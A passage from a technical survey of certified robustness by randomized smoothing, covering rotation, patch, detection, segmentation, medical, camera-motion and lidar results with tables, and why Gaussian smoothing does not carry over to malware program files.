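3. Find an upper limit on the L2 distance from any rotation in the range to the nearest sampled one. The program measures the distance at a finer set of angles and adds an allowance for how fast it can grow in between.
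4. Certify the whole range if this limit is smaller than every radius from step 2 and all the sampled rotations get the right label.

The certified regions then cover the whole path the image follows as it turns. Pixel noise works here because each radius only has to cover the rotations close to one sampled angle. The method also blackens everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, so the corners don't matter.

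Fischer and colleagues combine two layers of smoothing. The outer layer votes over random angles, and the inner layer uses pixel noise to absorb the interpolation error. According to results they corrected after finding a bug, this method certified 16% of ImageNet images for rotations of up to 30°. The guarantee holds only against an attacker who picks angles at random, because bounding the error over every possible angle took too much computation on large images.

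Rotation poses a difficulty for deployed systems. With L2 distance, a certificate for the picture a system receives also covers the unseen original if the two are within the certified radius of each other. With rotation it may not, because turning the received picture back doesn't restore the original. The TSS procedure starts from the original, so it can establish certified accuracy on a test set, but it can't be used to check whether an earlier rotation changed a deployed system's answer. Fischer and colleagues address this by computing limits on every original that could have produced the received picture, which takes a lot of computation. A faster version relies on an error limit estimated from training images. In 91 of 100 cases with handwritten digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 30°, it gave the right label and certified that the original would have received the same one.

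### Certified accuracy by type of change

Li and colleagues tested TSS on 500 ImageNet photographs. The attacks in the table searched the range for the most harmful parameters. All figures are percentages.

| Change | Range | Certified accuracy | Smoothed, under attack | Undefended, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±40% | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
| Brightness and contrast | ±40% each | 61.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 |
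| Gaussian blur | Squared radius up to 36 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 8.2 |
| Shift | Up to 100 pixels | 50.0 | 69.2 | 46.2 |
| Rotation | ±30° | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Scaling | ±30% | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |
| Blur, shift, brightness and contrast | Up to 10, 10 pixels, ±20%, ±20% | 32.8 | 47.4 | 4.0 |
| Rotation and brightness | ±30°, ±20% | 26.8 | 36.8 | 21.2 |

The certificates for light and blur are valuable, since undefended classifiers do very badly under these attacks. Under rotation and scaling, however, an undefended ImageNet classifier kept more of its accuracy under attack than TSS could certify, and under scaling it also did better than the smoothed classifier under attack. The cause is the pixel noise, which lowers clean accuracy to 46.2% in the rotation setting. The undefended figures carry no guarantee, but a fine search over angles varies only one parameter, so it is much less likely to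 miss an attack than a search over pixels. Someone worried only about moderate rotation or scaling of large photographs may therefore gain little from this kind of smoothing. The benefit is clearer on CIFAR-10, where TSS certified 63.6% accuracy for rotations of up to 30° and the undefended classifier scored 21.4% under attack.

Voting over random rotations can improve accuracy even without a proof. Fischer and colleagues let an ordinary ImageNet classifier vote this way, ignoring the interpolation error. On rotations chosen to cause errors, accuracy rose from 56% to 76%, which equals the classifier's accuracy on unaltered pictures. The test used the same rotated pictures for both versions, so an attack aimed at the smoothed version might have lowered its accuracy. Still, the result suggests that most of the loss in accuracy comes from the pixel noise that the proof requires.

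Real images often undergo several changes at once. One certificate can cover blur, shifts, brightness and contrast together, but certified accuracy fell to 32.8% even though the range for each was much narrower than in the separate tests. Rotation can be combined with brightness with little further loss of certified accuracy, and adding an arbitrary L2 change of up to 0.05 lowered it only from 26.8% to 26.6%. The main results don't cover rotation combined with scaling.

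Li and colleagues also tested changes they had no certificate for, including fog, snow and frost, at the highest severity in a standard collection. On ImageNet, a classifier smoothed for the four-part combination scored 21.9%. An undefended classifier scored 18.3%, and AugMix, a training method that offers no guarantees, scored 25.7%.

Some changes, such as zoom blur, have no convenient formula for how they compose when one is applied after another. *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) trains a neural network to imitate the change, then adds noise both to the change's parameter and inside the network. The second noise compensates for the part of the change that doesn't compose, and the larger that part is, the smaller the certified radius. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 44.6% for zoom blur and 45.3% for pixelation, both up to strength 0.5 on the method's own scales, and 25.0% for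 defocus blur up to strength 5.

The calculation first gives a radius R for the network's imitation of the real change. If the two differ by less than ε in L2 distance, the radius for the real change is more than R × (1 − Aε), where A is a constant that depends on the network. Hao and colleagues apply this correction in their results. The correction requires a reliable limit on the network's largest error, which is harder to establish than its typical error.

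### Stickers and the vote margin

A patch attack makes arbitrary changes to one connected region of a picture, so it is a natural model for a sticker. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) cites an attack that reduced accuracy on ImageNet to zero with a square covering 2% of the picture.

Their defence is a form of ablation. It shows the base classifier one narrow vertical column of the picture, hides the rest, and repeats this for every position of the column. Columns that run off one side continue on the other, so a picture w pixels wide gives exactly w ablated copies. A CIFAR-10 picture gives only 32, so the defence can classify them all. This is called de-randomized smoothing, and its certificate is certain because there is no sampling error. Using every column instead of a random sample raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10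 by seven percentage points.

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose a patch can touch at most D of the copies. The attack doesn't change the other copies, so their labels stay the same. In the worst case, all D touched copies switch from the leading label to the runner-up. The leader loses D votes and the runner-up gains D, so the lead shrinks by 2D. The patch therefore cannot overturn a lead of more than 2D votes, whatever its content or position.

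For columns, D follows from the two widths. A column of width s touches a patch of width m if it starts anywhere from s − 1 pixels left of the patch up to the patch's last pixel. That makes

D = m + s − 1.

Levine and Feizi used columns four pixels wide on CIFAR-10 and tested patches of five by five pixels, so D is 8 and the lead must exceed 16 votes. Suppose 25 columns vote for "cat" and 5 for "dog". The worst possible patch changes this to 17 against 13, so "cat" still wins and the picture is certified. If the vote is 22 against 8, the same patch could change it to 14 against 16, so the picture is not certified. Even if all 32 columns agree, the method cannot certify a picture against a patch more than 12 pixels wide.

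The defence certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 images against these patches, with a clean accuracy of 83.8%. An earlier method, which tracked the possible range of every value in the network, certified 30.3%. On ImageNet, column voting certified only 13.9% of images against patches of 42 by 42 pixels, with a clean accuracy of 44.6%.

As with Gaussian noise, later gains came from base classifiers that are more accurate on the altered copies. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) replaced the usual convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of a picture, with a vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts the picture into squares and relates them all to each other, so it can leave out the hidden ones. Certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of an ImageNet picture rose from 18.3% with a standard 50-layer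 network to 38.3% with a large transformer. Widening the columns from 19 to 37 pixels then raised clean accuracy from 69.3% to 73.2% and left certified accuracy almost unchanged.

### Masking the patch

*Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) divides the leading certified patch defences into de-randomized smoothing and masking. Masking hides a small part of the picture at a time. Its best-known form is PatchCleanser, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2022. PatchCleanser uses a grid of masks arranged so that at least one completely hides the patch, wherever it is. To certify a test picture, it applies every pair of masks to the clean version and checks that the classifier gives the right label each time. With 36 masks, this takes 666 checks, including each mask paired with itself.

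If the picture passes, no patch can change the final answer. One of the masks hides the whole patch, and under that mask the attacked picture looks the same as the clean one, so the label is right whichever second mask is added. If a first mask gives a wrong label, adding the mask that hides the patch always brings back the right one. The defence can therefore recognise the right label because it stays the same under every second mask.

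The classifier receives most of the picture instead of a narrow column, so accuracy is much higher. The table lists ImageNet percentages for patches covering different shares of the picture.

| Defence | Source of figures | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% | Certified, 2% | Certified, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column voting, 50-layer network | Salman and colleagues | 51.5 | 22.8 | 18.3 | 15.3 |
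| Column voting, vision transformer | Salman and colleagues | 69.3 | 43.8 | 38.3 | 34.3 |
| PatchCleanser, vision transformer | Lyu and colleagues | 83.9 | 66.4 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| PatchCURE, a faster successor | Zhou and colleagues | 81.4 | – | 53.4 | – |

The PatchCleanser figures come from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) and the PatchCURE figures from *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026). *CertMask* reports 75.5% at the 2% size for its own method, which needs only one round of masking, but its proofs don't appear to support that figure. The method arranges the masks so that a fixed number k of them hide any possible patch. If the masked copies disagree, it returns a label that occurs exactly k times, on the assumption that these are the copies in which a mask hides the patch. The theorems establish that the masks cover every patch often enough, but they don't rule out a patch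 that changes the label on exactly k of the other copies, which would make the method return the attacker's label.

Masking can fail when a small detail determines the class. It certified less than 5% of traffic signs until Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained the classifier on masked signs (*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*).

### How well patch certificates fit physical attacks

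A certificate specifies the patch size in pixels, but the size of a sticker in a photograph depends on the camera's distance. Column voting handles this fairly well, because the winning class's lead in votes on each picture determines the widest patch it can withstand. Levine and Feizi also found that the best column width hardly depended on the patch size, so one classifier can work for many sizes. Masks, however, must be large enough to cover a patch size chosen in advance. If the patch is larger, part of it may stick out from every mask, and the guarantee no longer holds.

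The patch's shape also matters because the column proof uses only its width. The proof therefore covers a tall stripe, or several stickers one above the other, provided they all fit within the same m columns. But a thin strip across the full width of the picture touches every column, so no lead is large enough to certify the prediction.

Two patches side by side can touch twice as many columns, so the lead has to exceed 4D. An ImageNet picture with columns 19 pixels wide and two patches each 32 pixels wide needs a lead of more than 200 votes out of 224. Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor a leading smoothing defence could certify any 224-by-224-pixel picture against two 48-by-48-pixel patches. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) criticises de-randomized smoothing for relying on assumptions about patch size and placement that can fail, for example when marks in medical images are irregular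 or scattered.

Another difficulty is that the picture a system receives may already contain the patch. A vote margin can still certify it. If the received picture has a lead of more than 2D, every version that differs from it by one patch gets the same label, including the original. To guarantee a lead of more than 2D after an attack, the original needs a lead of more than 4D. Zhou and colleagues prove that PatchCURE cannot certify any picture whose patch has fooled the base classifier, although it often recovers the right label.

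One proposed masking method issues certificates by checking combinations of up to four masks. For patches of 32 by 32 pixels, 15.6% of clean ImageNet pictures met the condition that guarantees a certificate both before and after an attack, compared with 12.1% for the smoothing defence. On 500 pictures with patches from an actual attack, the masking method certified 24.8% of those that fooled the base classifier, while PatchCURE certified none. But PatchCURE labelled more of the attacked pictures correctly, 62.2% compared with 49.0%. The better choice depends on whether the system needs a certificate for each answer or only the highest accuracy.

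None of these patch defences certifies a sticker together with an arbitrary change of light or camera angle. A patch certificate compares the same photograph with and without the sticker. The light and angle can be anything, as long as they are the same in both versions. If the sticker also casts a shadow beyond its edges or makes the camera adjust its exposure, pixels outside the patch change and the certificate no longer applies. Levine and Feizi found that small changes spread over the whole picture reduced their classifier's accuracy somewhat more than an undefended classifier's.

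## What has been reported on road, medical and other applied image tasks?

An image classifier gives one label to a whole picture, but cars, robots and medical software usually also have to locate things within it. Researchers have therefore extended smoothing to detectors, which draw a box around each object, and to segmentation networks, which label every pixel. The certificates work best for large regions, such as roads and lungs, and for small camera movements. They often fail for small objects and near edges. Nearly all the tests used stored pictures or simulators. The one physical trial, with a robot arm, measured accuracy without computing certificates.

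### Boxes around objects

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and the coordinates of its corners. Coordinates are numbers, so they can't be smoothed by majority vote. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) instead takes their median over the noisy copies. Averaging them gives a weak guarantee, because a few extreme values can move an average a long way.

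Their certificate follows from the Gaussian theorem. Pick any position in the picture, and count each noisy copy that places the left edge of a box to the left of it as a vote. An attack of L2 size d can change the share of these votes only as far as the theorem allows. The median after the attack must therefore lie between two percentiles of the values before the attack:

Φ(−d/σ) and Φ(d/σ).

Chiang and colleagues set sigma to 0.25 and allowed attacks of size up to 0.36, so the median must stay between the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If those percentiles of a car's left edge are pixels 100 and 104, no such attack can move the median outside that range. The bound for averages is much weaker. In a picture 600 pixels wide, it would allow the same attack to move an edge from pixel 300 to anywhere between pixels 45 and 555.

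Detectors also return a varying number of boxes in no fixed order, so it is unclear which boxes in two noisy copies mark the same object. Chiang and colleagues group the boxes by label and by position in a three-by-three grid, then sort each group by location. They treat a missing box as one with infinite coordinates. An object that is alone in its group therefore loses its certificate if the detector misses it in more than about 7.5% of the copies.

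The limits on the coordinates determine the worst box an attack could produce. A detection counts as certified if its label cannot change and the worst box still overlaps the true one by more than 50%. Overlap here is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

The test used YOLOv3, a standard detector, on 5,000 everyday photographs from the COCO collection, with 2,000 noisy copies of each. The score was average precision, which rises when a detector finds objects and falls when it draws false boxes. Without smoothing, YOLOv3 scored 48.7%. Smoothing reduced this to 32.0% on unaltered photographs, and the certified score was 4.2%, even with a denoiser in front of the detector. Without the denoiser, the certified score was 0.4%. Two other detectors did slightly better than YOLOv3 before smoothing but had certified scores below 2%. Chiang and colleagues judge these results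 far too low for real use.

The smoothed detector may be much more robust than its certified score of 4.2% suggests. That score is strict, because it counts every extra box that an attack might produce as a false detection. An actual attack reduced the share of objects the detector found by only 1.1%, but the attack was fairly weak. It took 20 steps and used five noisy copies to estimate the direction of each.

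### A label for every pixel

In segmentation, a majority vote can be taken over the noisy copies separately for each pixel. But a street photograph from the Cityscapes collection has about two million pixels, and the votes on some of them are always mixed, so a single certificate for the whole picture would have a radius close to zero. If each pixel has its own certificate, with a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, a single picture could contain about 2,000 false certificates.

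*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) solves the first problem by setting a required vote share, τ, in advance. The classifier abstains on any pixel whose leading label does not get more than that share of the votes. All other pixels have the same certified radius, σ × Φ⁻¹(τ). With τ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.17.

The Holm correction, a standard method for running many statistical tests at once, addresses the second problem. It ranks the pixels by the strength of their evidence. The pixel with the strongest evidence must pass a test with a failure probability of 0.001 divided by the number of pixels. For the next pixel, the divisor is one smaller, and so on until a pixel fails. The chance of even one false certificate in the picture is then at most 0.001.

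This correction requires few extra votes. With 100 noisy copies, a pixel tested alone needs 89 votes to show that its true share of votes is above 75%. A pixel tested among two million needs 98, or 97 once more than three quarters of the pixels have passed.

Fischer and colleagues tested 100 images each from Cityscapes and Pascal Context. Pascal Context has 59 classes and its photographs are more varied than those in Cityscapes. The figures are percentages of pixels.

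| Pictures | Radius | Accuracy without defence | Certified accuracy | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 0.17 | 97 | 88 | 11 |
| Cityscapes | 0.34 | 97 | 34 | 40 |
| Cityscapes, processed at half size | 0.34 | 96 | 86 | 10 |
| Pascal Context | 0.17 | 77 | 55 | 22 |
| Pascal Context | 0.34 | 77 | 17 | 41 |

The smoothed networks were trained with sigma at 0.25, and their accuracy on full-size images collapsed when the noise was doubled. On Cityscapes, halving the width and height of the noisy image before segmenting it prevented this, because shrinking an image averages out some of the noise.

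The 88% is further from practical use than it looks, because a radius of 0.17 is tiny for such large pictures. Within that radius, an attacker who has to save the picture in an ordinary image file could change only about 1,850 of its 6.3 million colour values, by one grey level each. Accuracy per pixel also overstates the result, since large areas such as road and buildings dominate a street scene. The mean overlap between predicted and true regions, which gives every class equal weight, fell from 0.81 without defence to 0.59.

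Many abstentions occur where objects meet. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) measured this at radius 0.17 in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*. On Cityscapes, the method of Fischer and colleagues abstained on 19.3% of boundary pixels and 5.1% of other pixels. On ACDC, which contains street scenes in bad weather and at night, it abstained on 35.0% of boundary pixels and 20.2% of other pixels. Small and thin objects consist largely of boundary pixels, so the method is likely to abstain on them most often.

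When the votes for a pixel are mixed, they are often split between related labels, such as car and truck. Anani and colleagues certify such a pixel under a broader label, such as "vehicle", instead of abstaining. They use one batch of noisy copies to choose how broad each pixel's label should be and a new batch to test that label, so the statistical guarantee still holds. Abstentions fell from 7.3% to 5.2% of all pixels on Cityscapes and from 21.8% to 16.4% on ACDC.

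A score that gives less credit for broader labels rose only from 0.89 to 0.90 on Cityscapes and from 0.62 to 0.63 on ACDC, so the extra certificates add little detail. They may still be useful, as Anani and colleagues argue, because driving may only require knowing whether the surface ahead is drivable. Both segmentation studies added digital noise to stored photographs, and neither tested a vehicle.

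### Medical images

Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, applied the same kind of per-pixel certificate to five public collections of chest X-rays, skin photographs and colonoscopy images. The images came from real patients, but the noise was added digitally and there was no clinical trial. A diffusion model trained on ordinary photographs removed the noise before a standard segmentation network outlined the organs or lesions.

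They measured quality with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas. A perfect outline scores 1. The table gives results on the JSRT collection of chest X-rays for their most robust network, ResUNet++.

| Structure | Without defence | Certified, radius 0.17 | Radius 0.34 | Radius 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
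| Heart | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Collarbones | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

The lungs and heart remain recognisable under heavy noise, but the collarbones are thin, and denoising can erase fine detail. The certified score also varied with the type of image. At radius 0.34, it was 0.83 for skin lesions and 0.45 for colonoscopy images.

These scores leave out the pixels on which the network abstained, which makes the outlines look more complete than they are. At radius 0.67, the network abstained on about 12% of the pixels in the JSRT images. The test sets were also small. For JSRT, Laousy and colleagues tested on a fifth of the 247 X-rays.

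The choice of network can affect the certified score more than the choice of organ. On lung X-rays from the Shenzhen collection, ResUNet++ had a certified score of 0.90 at radius 0.67, while DeepLabV2, another common network, scored 0.04. Yet DeepLabV2 scored 0.85 at the same radius on lung X-rays from a different collection. A hospital therefore could not assume that a certified score from one set of X-rays would hold for its own.

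Laousy and colleagues also compared the denoiser with a network trained on noisy images. At radius 0.67, the noise-trained network scored close to zero on every structure, but it had been trained with a sigma of 0.25 and was tested with a sigma of 1. When tested with a sigma of 0.25, it scored 0.83 on collarbones, compared with 0.78 for the denoiser. The comparison shows that the denoiser adapts to different noise levels without retraining, but not that it beats a network trained for the noise level being tested.

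### Robots with moving cameras

A robot may see an object from a slightly different position than expected. To account for this, *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) adds the noise to the camera's position instead of to the pixels. A program uses a 3D model of the room to draw the scene from many random positions near the real one. The classifier labels each view, and the most common label becomes the prediction. Movements along one axis add up, so the certified radius is again σ × Φ⁻¹(p), measured in centimetres or degrees.

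The test used 120 views of 20 objects in a simulated room. The table shows percentages for a 50-layer network trained on randomly moved views. The middle column gives the percentage of views that the network, without smoothing, classified correctly under all 100 camera movements tried within the range.

| Camera movement | Range | Unsmoothed, worst of 100 movements | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
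| Forwards or backwards | ±10 cm | 77.5 | 81.7 |
| Sideways | ±5 cm | 63.3 | 70.8 |
| Up or down | ±5 cm | 84.2 | 89.2 |
| Roll | ±7° | 86.7 | 88.3 |
| Pitch (tilting up or down) | ±2.5° | 85.0 | 86.7 |
| Yaw (turning left or right) | ±2.5° | 93.3 | 96.7 |

In every row, the accuracy guaranteed with smoothing is higher than the accuracy measured without it, so smoothing is clearly worthwhile here. For rotated ImageNet photographs, however, an undefended classifier did better under attack than smoothing could guarantee. One likely reason for the contrast is that smoothing needs no pixel noise here, because the 3D model supplies a clean view from every position. Some of the differences in the table are only two views out of 120, and the experiments moved the camera along or around only one axis at a time.

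The method depends on a dense 3D model of the whole environment, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge can be hard to obtain. They also ran a trial with a real robot arm, using a camera on its hand to view six objects from 114 positions, with movements of up to 1.25 cm or 2.5°. They measured accuracy without certification, trying ten movements along or around each axis. Smoothing over ten samples improved the result by zero to four of the 114 positions, depending on the axis. The trial shows that smoothing can run on a physical robot, but the gains are too small to establish much more.

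Later work has tried to reduce the computation these certificates require or make them more certain. *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2024) goes back to adding noise to the pixels to avoid drawing so many views of the scene. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* argues that certificates with any chance of being false are not good enough for safety-critical uses, and proposes a method without random sampling.

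Such exact methods have so far handled much smaller problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a test based on the same simulated room. The camera moved by around a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025°, 10,000 times less than the 10 cm and 2.5° that smoothing covered. The networks had only four or six convolutional layers, and the pictures were 32 by 56 pixels.

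*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) still describes robustness to camera motion as an open problem. Without smoothing, it calculates limits on each pixel value as the camera moves and applies them to a classifier for airport runways. A robot needs more than a stable label, and *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) extends this line of research to the actions a robot takes in response to what it sees.

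### Cameras and lidar on the road

Many self-driving systems combine a camera with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of 3D points. *COMMIT* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) certifies whether such a system still detects the car in front when that car turns or its distance changes. It divides the range of angles into steps of 0.1°, adds Gaussian noise to both the picture and the points at each step, and uses medians to bound the detector's confidence and the coordinates of its box.

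The calculation combines the two sensors in one formula. Let M₁ be the largest L2 distance between the picture at any angle in the range and the picture at the nearest sampled angle, and let M₂ be the same for the point cloud. With noise levels σ₁ and σ₂, the quantity that replaces d/σ in the median certificate is

√( (M₁/σ₁)² + (M₂/σ₂)² ).

Each sensor can therefore have its own noise level. To limit M₁ and M₂, the method assumes that the change within each small step is greatest at that step's ends. Huang and colleagues checked this assumption by experiment but did not prove it, so the certificates depend on it.

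All the tests used CARLA, a driving simulator, with 62 scenes for each type of change. The pictures were only 64 by 87 pixels, and the training and test scenes came from the same simulated town. The table gives the percentage of scenes with a certificate when the car in front turns. "Detected" means detected with at least 80% confidence, and "box" means that the predicted box overlaps the true one by at least 50%.

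| System | Sensors | Detected, ±10° | Box, ±10° | Detected, ±30° | Box, ±30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8 | 0 | 75.8 | 0 |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| CLOCs | Both | 88.7 | 100 | 50.0 | 53.2 |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

For turns of up to 30°, the headline results are certified detection in every scene and a certified box in 53.2% of scenes, but they come from different systems. FocalsConv always detects the car but does not guarantee the car's location. CLOCs is the only system in the table with both kinds of certificate, and at ±30° both can hold in at most half of the scenes. At ±10° both hold in at least 88.7%, which is much closer to what a car would need.

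A fifth system, MVX-Net, had no certified boxes either. Its reported certified detection rate of 99.71% at ±30° must be a mistake, because it does not correspond to a whole number of scenes out of 62 and is higher than the 93.55% that the same smoothed system achieved under an actual attack.

Smoothing also made some systems worse at detection. Under attacks of up to 20°, CLOCs detected the car in every scene without smoothing but in only 50.0% of scenes with it. At ±30°, however, smoothing raised detection from 3.2% to 50.0%. The lidar-only system found the car in every unaltered scene before smoothing, but its smoothed version never reached 80% confidence under attack.

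Changes in distance were harder to certify. When the car in front could be anywhere from 10 to 15 metres away, CLOCs had its detection certified in 61.3% of scenes and its box in 48.4%. FocalsConv had neither certified in any scene.

*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024) applies smoothing to another driving task, using a network that predicts a person's path from earlier positions. In one example, an attack on those positions moved the unsmoothed prediction by more than two metres, while the smoothed prediction stayed within its certified limits under attack. In another, an ordinary detector and tracker supplied the positions from real driving recordings in the nuScenes collection, and their errors alone threw the unsmoothed prediction far off. A certificate for the predictor covers such errors only up to a chosen size, so a guarantee for the whole system would also need a limit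 on the detector's errors.

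## Why does Gaussian noise not carry over to program files?

Gaussian smoothing relies on two properties of images: a small change in a pixel's value is a small change in colour, and the original and altered images have the same number of pixels. Program files have neither property. Some researchers instead add Gaussian noise to numbers that a detector computes from the file, but a certified radius for those numbers is not enough to determine which edits to the file are safe.

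### Bytes are labels

Huang and colleagues illustrate their method with a program that contains these six bytes, written as numbers from 0 to 255:

85 139 236 131 236 92

These six bytes encode three instructions found at the start of many functions. The first byte, 85, saves the contents of a register, which is a small storage slot in the processor. The next two bytes put a new value into that register, and the last three reserve 92 bytes of working memory.

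Gaussian noise might turn the 85 into 85.4, which is not a byte. Rounding restores whole numbers, but the size of a change still doesn't indicate its effect on the program. If the first byte changes from 85 to 86, the program saves the wrong register, loses the value in the correct one and may crash. If the last byte changes from 92 to 124, the program reserves 32 bytes more than it needs, which is usually harmless. The L2 distance is 1 for the damaging change and 32 for the harmless one.

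### Length and alignment

L2 distance is defined only for inputs of equal length. Software can resize a photograph, but averaging neighbouring bytes of a program would produce nonsense. Padding short files, as MalConv does, makes the lengths equal but leaves a worse problem. Suppose someone inserts the byte 144, an instruction that does nothing, in front of the example. The first six positions now contain:

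144 85 139 236 131 236

All six values have changed, and the L2 distance over these positions is 242. In a real file the shift continues to the end. If a million bytes of compressed data follow the insertion, their values look random, and shifting them by one position typically produces an L2 change of about 105,000. With 100,000 votes, smoothing can certify an L2 radius of at most 3.81 sigma, so covering this one inserted byte would require a sigma of about 27,000, although byte values never exceed 255. Counting the changed positions instead of measuring the size of the changes doesn't help, because almost all of the million positions change.

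Shifting a photograph causes a similar problem, but smoothing over random shifts can solve it because a single number describes how far the whole picture has moved. An inserted byte moves only the bytes after it, and an attacker can insert bytes in many places at once, so no single number describes how far the file's contents have moved.

### Links between distant bytes

Distant parts of a program file also depend on each other. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) gives an example file whose .text section is 3,584 bytes long. The header stores this size as the four bytes 0, 14, 0 and 0. If the 14 becomes 15, the header gives a size of 3,840 bytes, and the section appears to extend past its real end. Anyone who lengthens a section must also correct header entries that may be thousands of bytes away.

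A distance that treats every byte separately ignores these links, so the files within a given distance include many that don't run. Huang and colleagues point out that a certificate is still valid when it covers these extra files. But the radius can be smaller than necessary, because the proof has to allow for the worst file in the set, even if that file doesn't run and is therefore useless to an attacker.

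### The random copies need not run

The altered copies used in smoothing don't have to run, since only the base classifier reads them. Huang and colleagues note that a static detector can learn to make weak predictions from files with pieces missing. A dynamic detector can't use such copies because it would have to execute them.

In *Certified Robustness of Malware Deep Learning Identification Model Based on Random Smoothing*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2023) add noise only to features that the malicious function does not need, because they worry that noise on every feature could destroy that function. They also replace Gaussian noise with Bernoulli noise, which is either present or absent in each feature. On three datasets, their average certified radius was 4.37, 2.67 and 2.72 times that of the comparison method.

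A copy without its malicious function may be harder to recognise as malware, but the certificate is still valid. If an attacker changes a feature that receives no noise, however, every copy contains the change, and the overlap argument fails completely. The certificate therefore covers only changes to the features that receive noise, so it rules out fewer attacks than one with the same radius over all the features.

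### What a radius in feature space covers

Extracted features seem to remove the obstacles, but it is hard to work out which files the resulting certificate covers. Anderson and Roth's EMBER software turns every Windows program, whatever its length, into a list of 2,381 numbers. If a developer adds independent Gaussian noise of the same strength to each number, the Gaussian theorem applies and the certificate is valid.

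Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, explain that a program generally cannot be reconstructed from its feature vector. They also argue that the size of a change hardly matters to a malware author, because nobody looks at a program's bytes, whereas an altered logo in an email must still look genuine.

Anderson and Roth's example file is 33,334 bytes long. Its features include that length, a creation time of 1,365,446,976 (in seconds since 1970) and the share of the file that each byte value makes up. Suppose a smoothed detector had a valid certificate of L2 radius 0.3 for these numbers without any rescaling. The certificate would then cover very different amounts of editing in different features:

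- Changing the creation time by one second is an L2 change of 1, so it is outside the radius. So is appending a single byte, because the file length goes up by 1.
- If the detector used only the byte shares, the same radius would cover appending almost 9,000 bytes with any content. Adding m bytes to a file of n bytes moves the shares by an L2 distance of at most √2 × m/(n + m). In a file ten times as long, the radius would cover ten times as many bytes.
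- EMBER uses section names to decide where in the list to record the section sizes. Renaming the .text section usually moves the value 3,584 to another place, which is an L2 change of more than 5,000.

If one edit can move the features by a distance of up to L, a radius of R guarantees protection against only R/L edits. For unscaled EMBER features, L is at least in the thousands, so a radius of 0.3 does not guarantee protection against even one edit.

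The same noise also affects some features much more than others. With 100,000 votes, a radius of 0.3 requires a sigma of at least 0.08. That is about 20 times the average byte share (1/256) but negligible beside a file length in the tens of thousands.

Developers can rescale the features, as *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* (2022) does to keep one set of features from dominating. The change that a given radius allows then depends on the scale they choose. If they divide the file length by one million, a radius of 0.3 allows the length to change by 300,000 bytes, provided that no other feature changes. If they divide it by two million, the same radius allows a change of 600,000 bytes, but the same noise also hides differences in length that are twice as large.

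Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) argue in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* that equal limits on all features describe unrealistic attacks. If δ is the list of changes to the features, they limit the length of Ωδ rather than the length of δ. The matrix Ω gives each feature its own weight and can account for features that tend to change together. They adapted randomized smoothing to such limits and report better certification than with equal limits. The weights can bring the certified region closer to the changes attackers make, but the guarantee still applies to feature vectors rather than program files.

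Easy edits can change a file's features considerably. In the attacks Erdemir and colleagues examined, added bytes changed the section information, the share of each byte value, and a related measure of how random the bytes look. Zero bytes make up 11.5% of Anderson and Roth's example file, and doubling the file's length by adding nonzero bytes would halve that share. Gimenez and colleagues therefore prefer guarantees that hold for a set of permitted transformations, however often the attacker applies them. They pursue these guarantees with monotonic detectors, whose malware score cannot fall when features increase.

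### Noise on byte embeddings

MalConv represents each byte as a set of learned numbers, called an embedding, and Gaussian noise can also be added to these numbers. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) added noise with sigma 0.3 to embeddings of eight numbers per byte. They report this detector's accuracy but no certified radii.

If every number in every embedding receives independent noise, the Gaussian theorem does give a radius R, and it is possible to convert that radius into a number of replaced bytes. Let m be the largest L2 distance between the embeddings of any two byte values. Replacing k bytes moves the whole input by at most m × √k, so the certificate covers every k smaller than

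(R/m)².

The radius R is likely to cover very few replaced bytes. With sigma at 0.3 and 100,000 unanimous votes, R is 1.14. If the embeddings are initialized from a standard normal distribution, a common default, two bytes typically start about 4 apart, so the radius does not cover even one typical replacement. Covering 100 replaced bytes would take a sigma of more than 2.6 times m, which would make individual bytes almost impossible to tell apart. Training can also move the embeddings further apart, which counteracts the noise but means the same radius covers fewer bytes.

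Inserted bytes remain a problem, since they shift all later embeddings just as they shift the bytes themselves.

### A certificate that does not follow from the theorem

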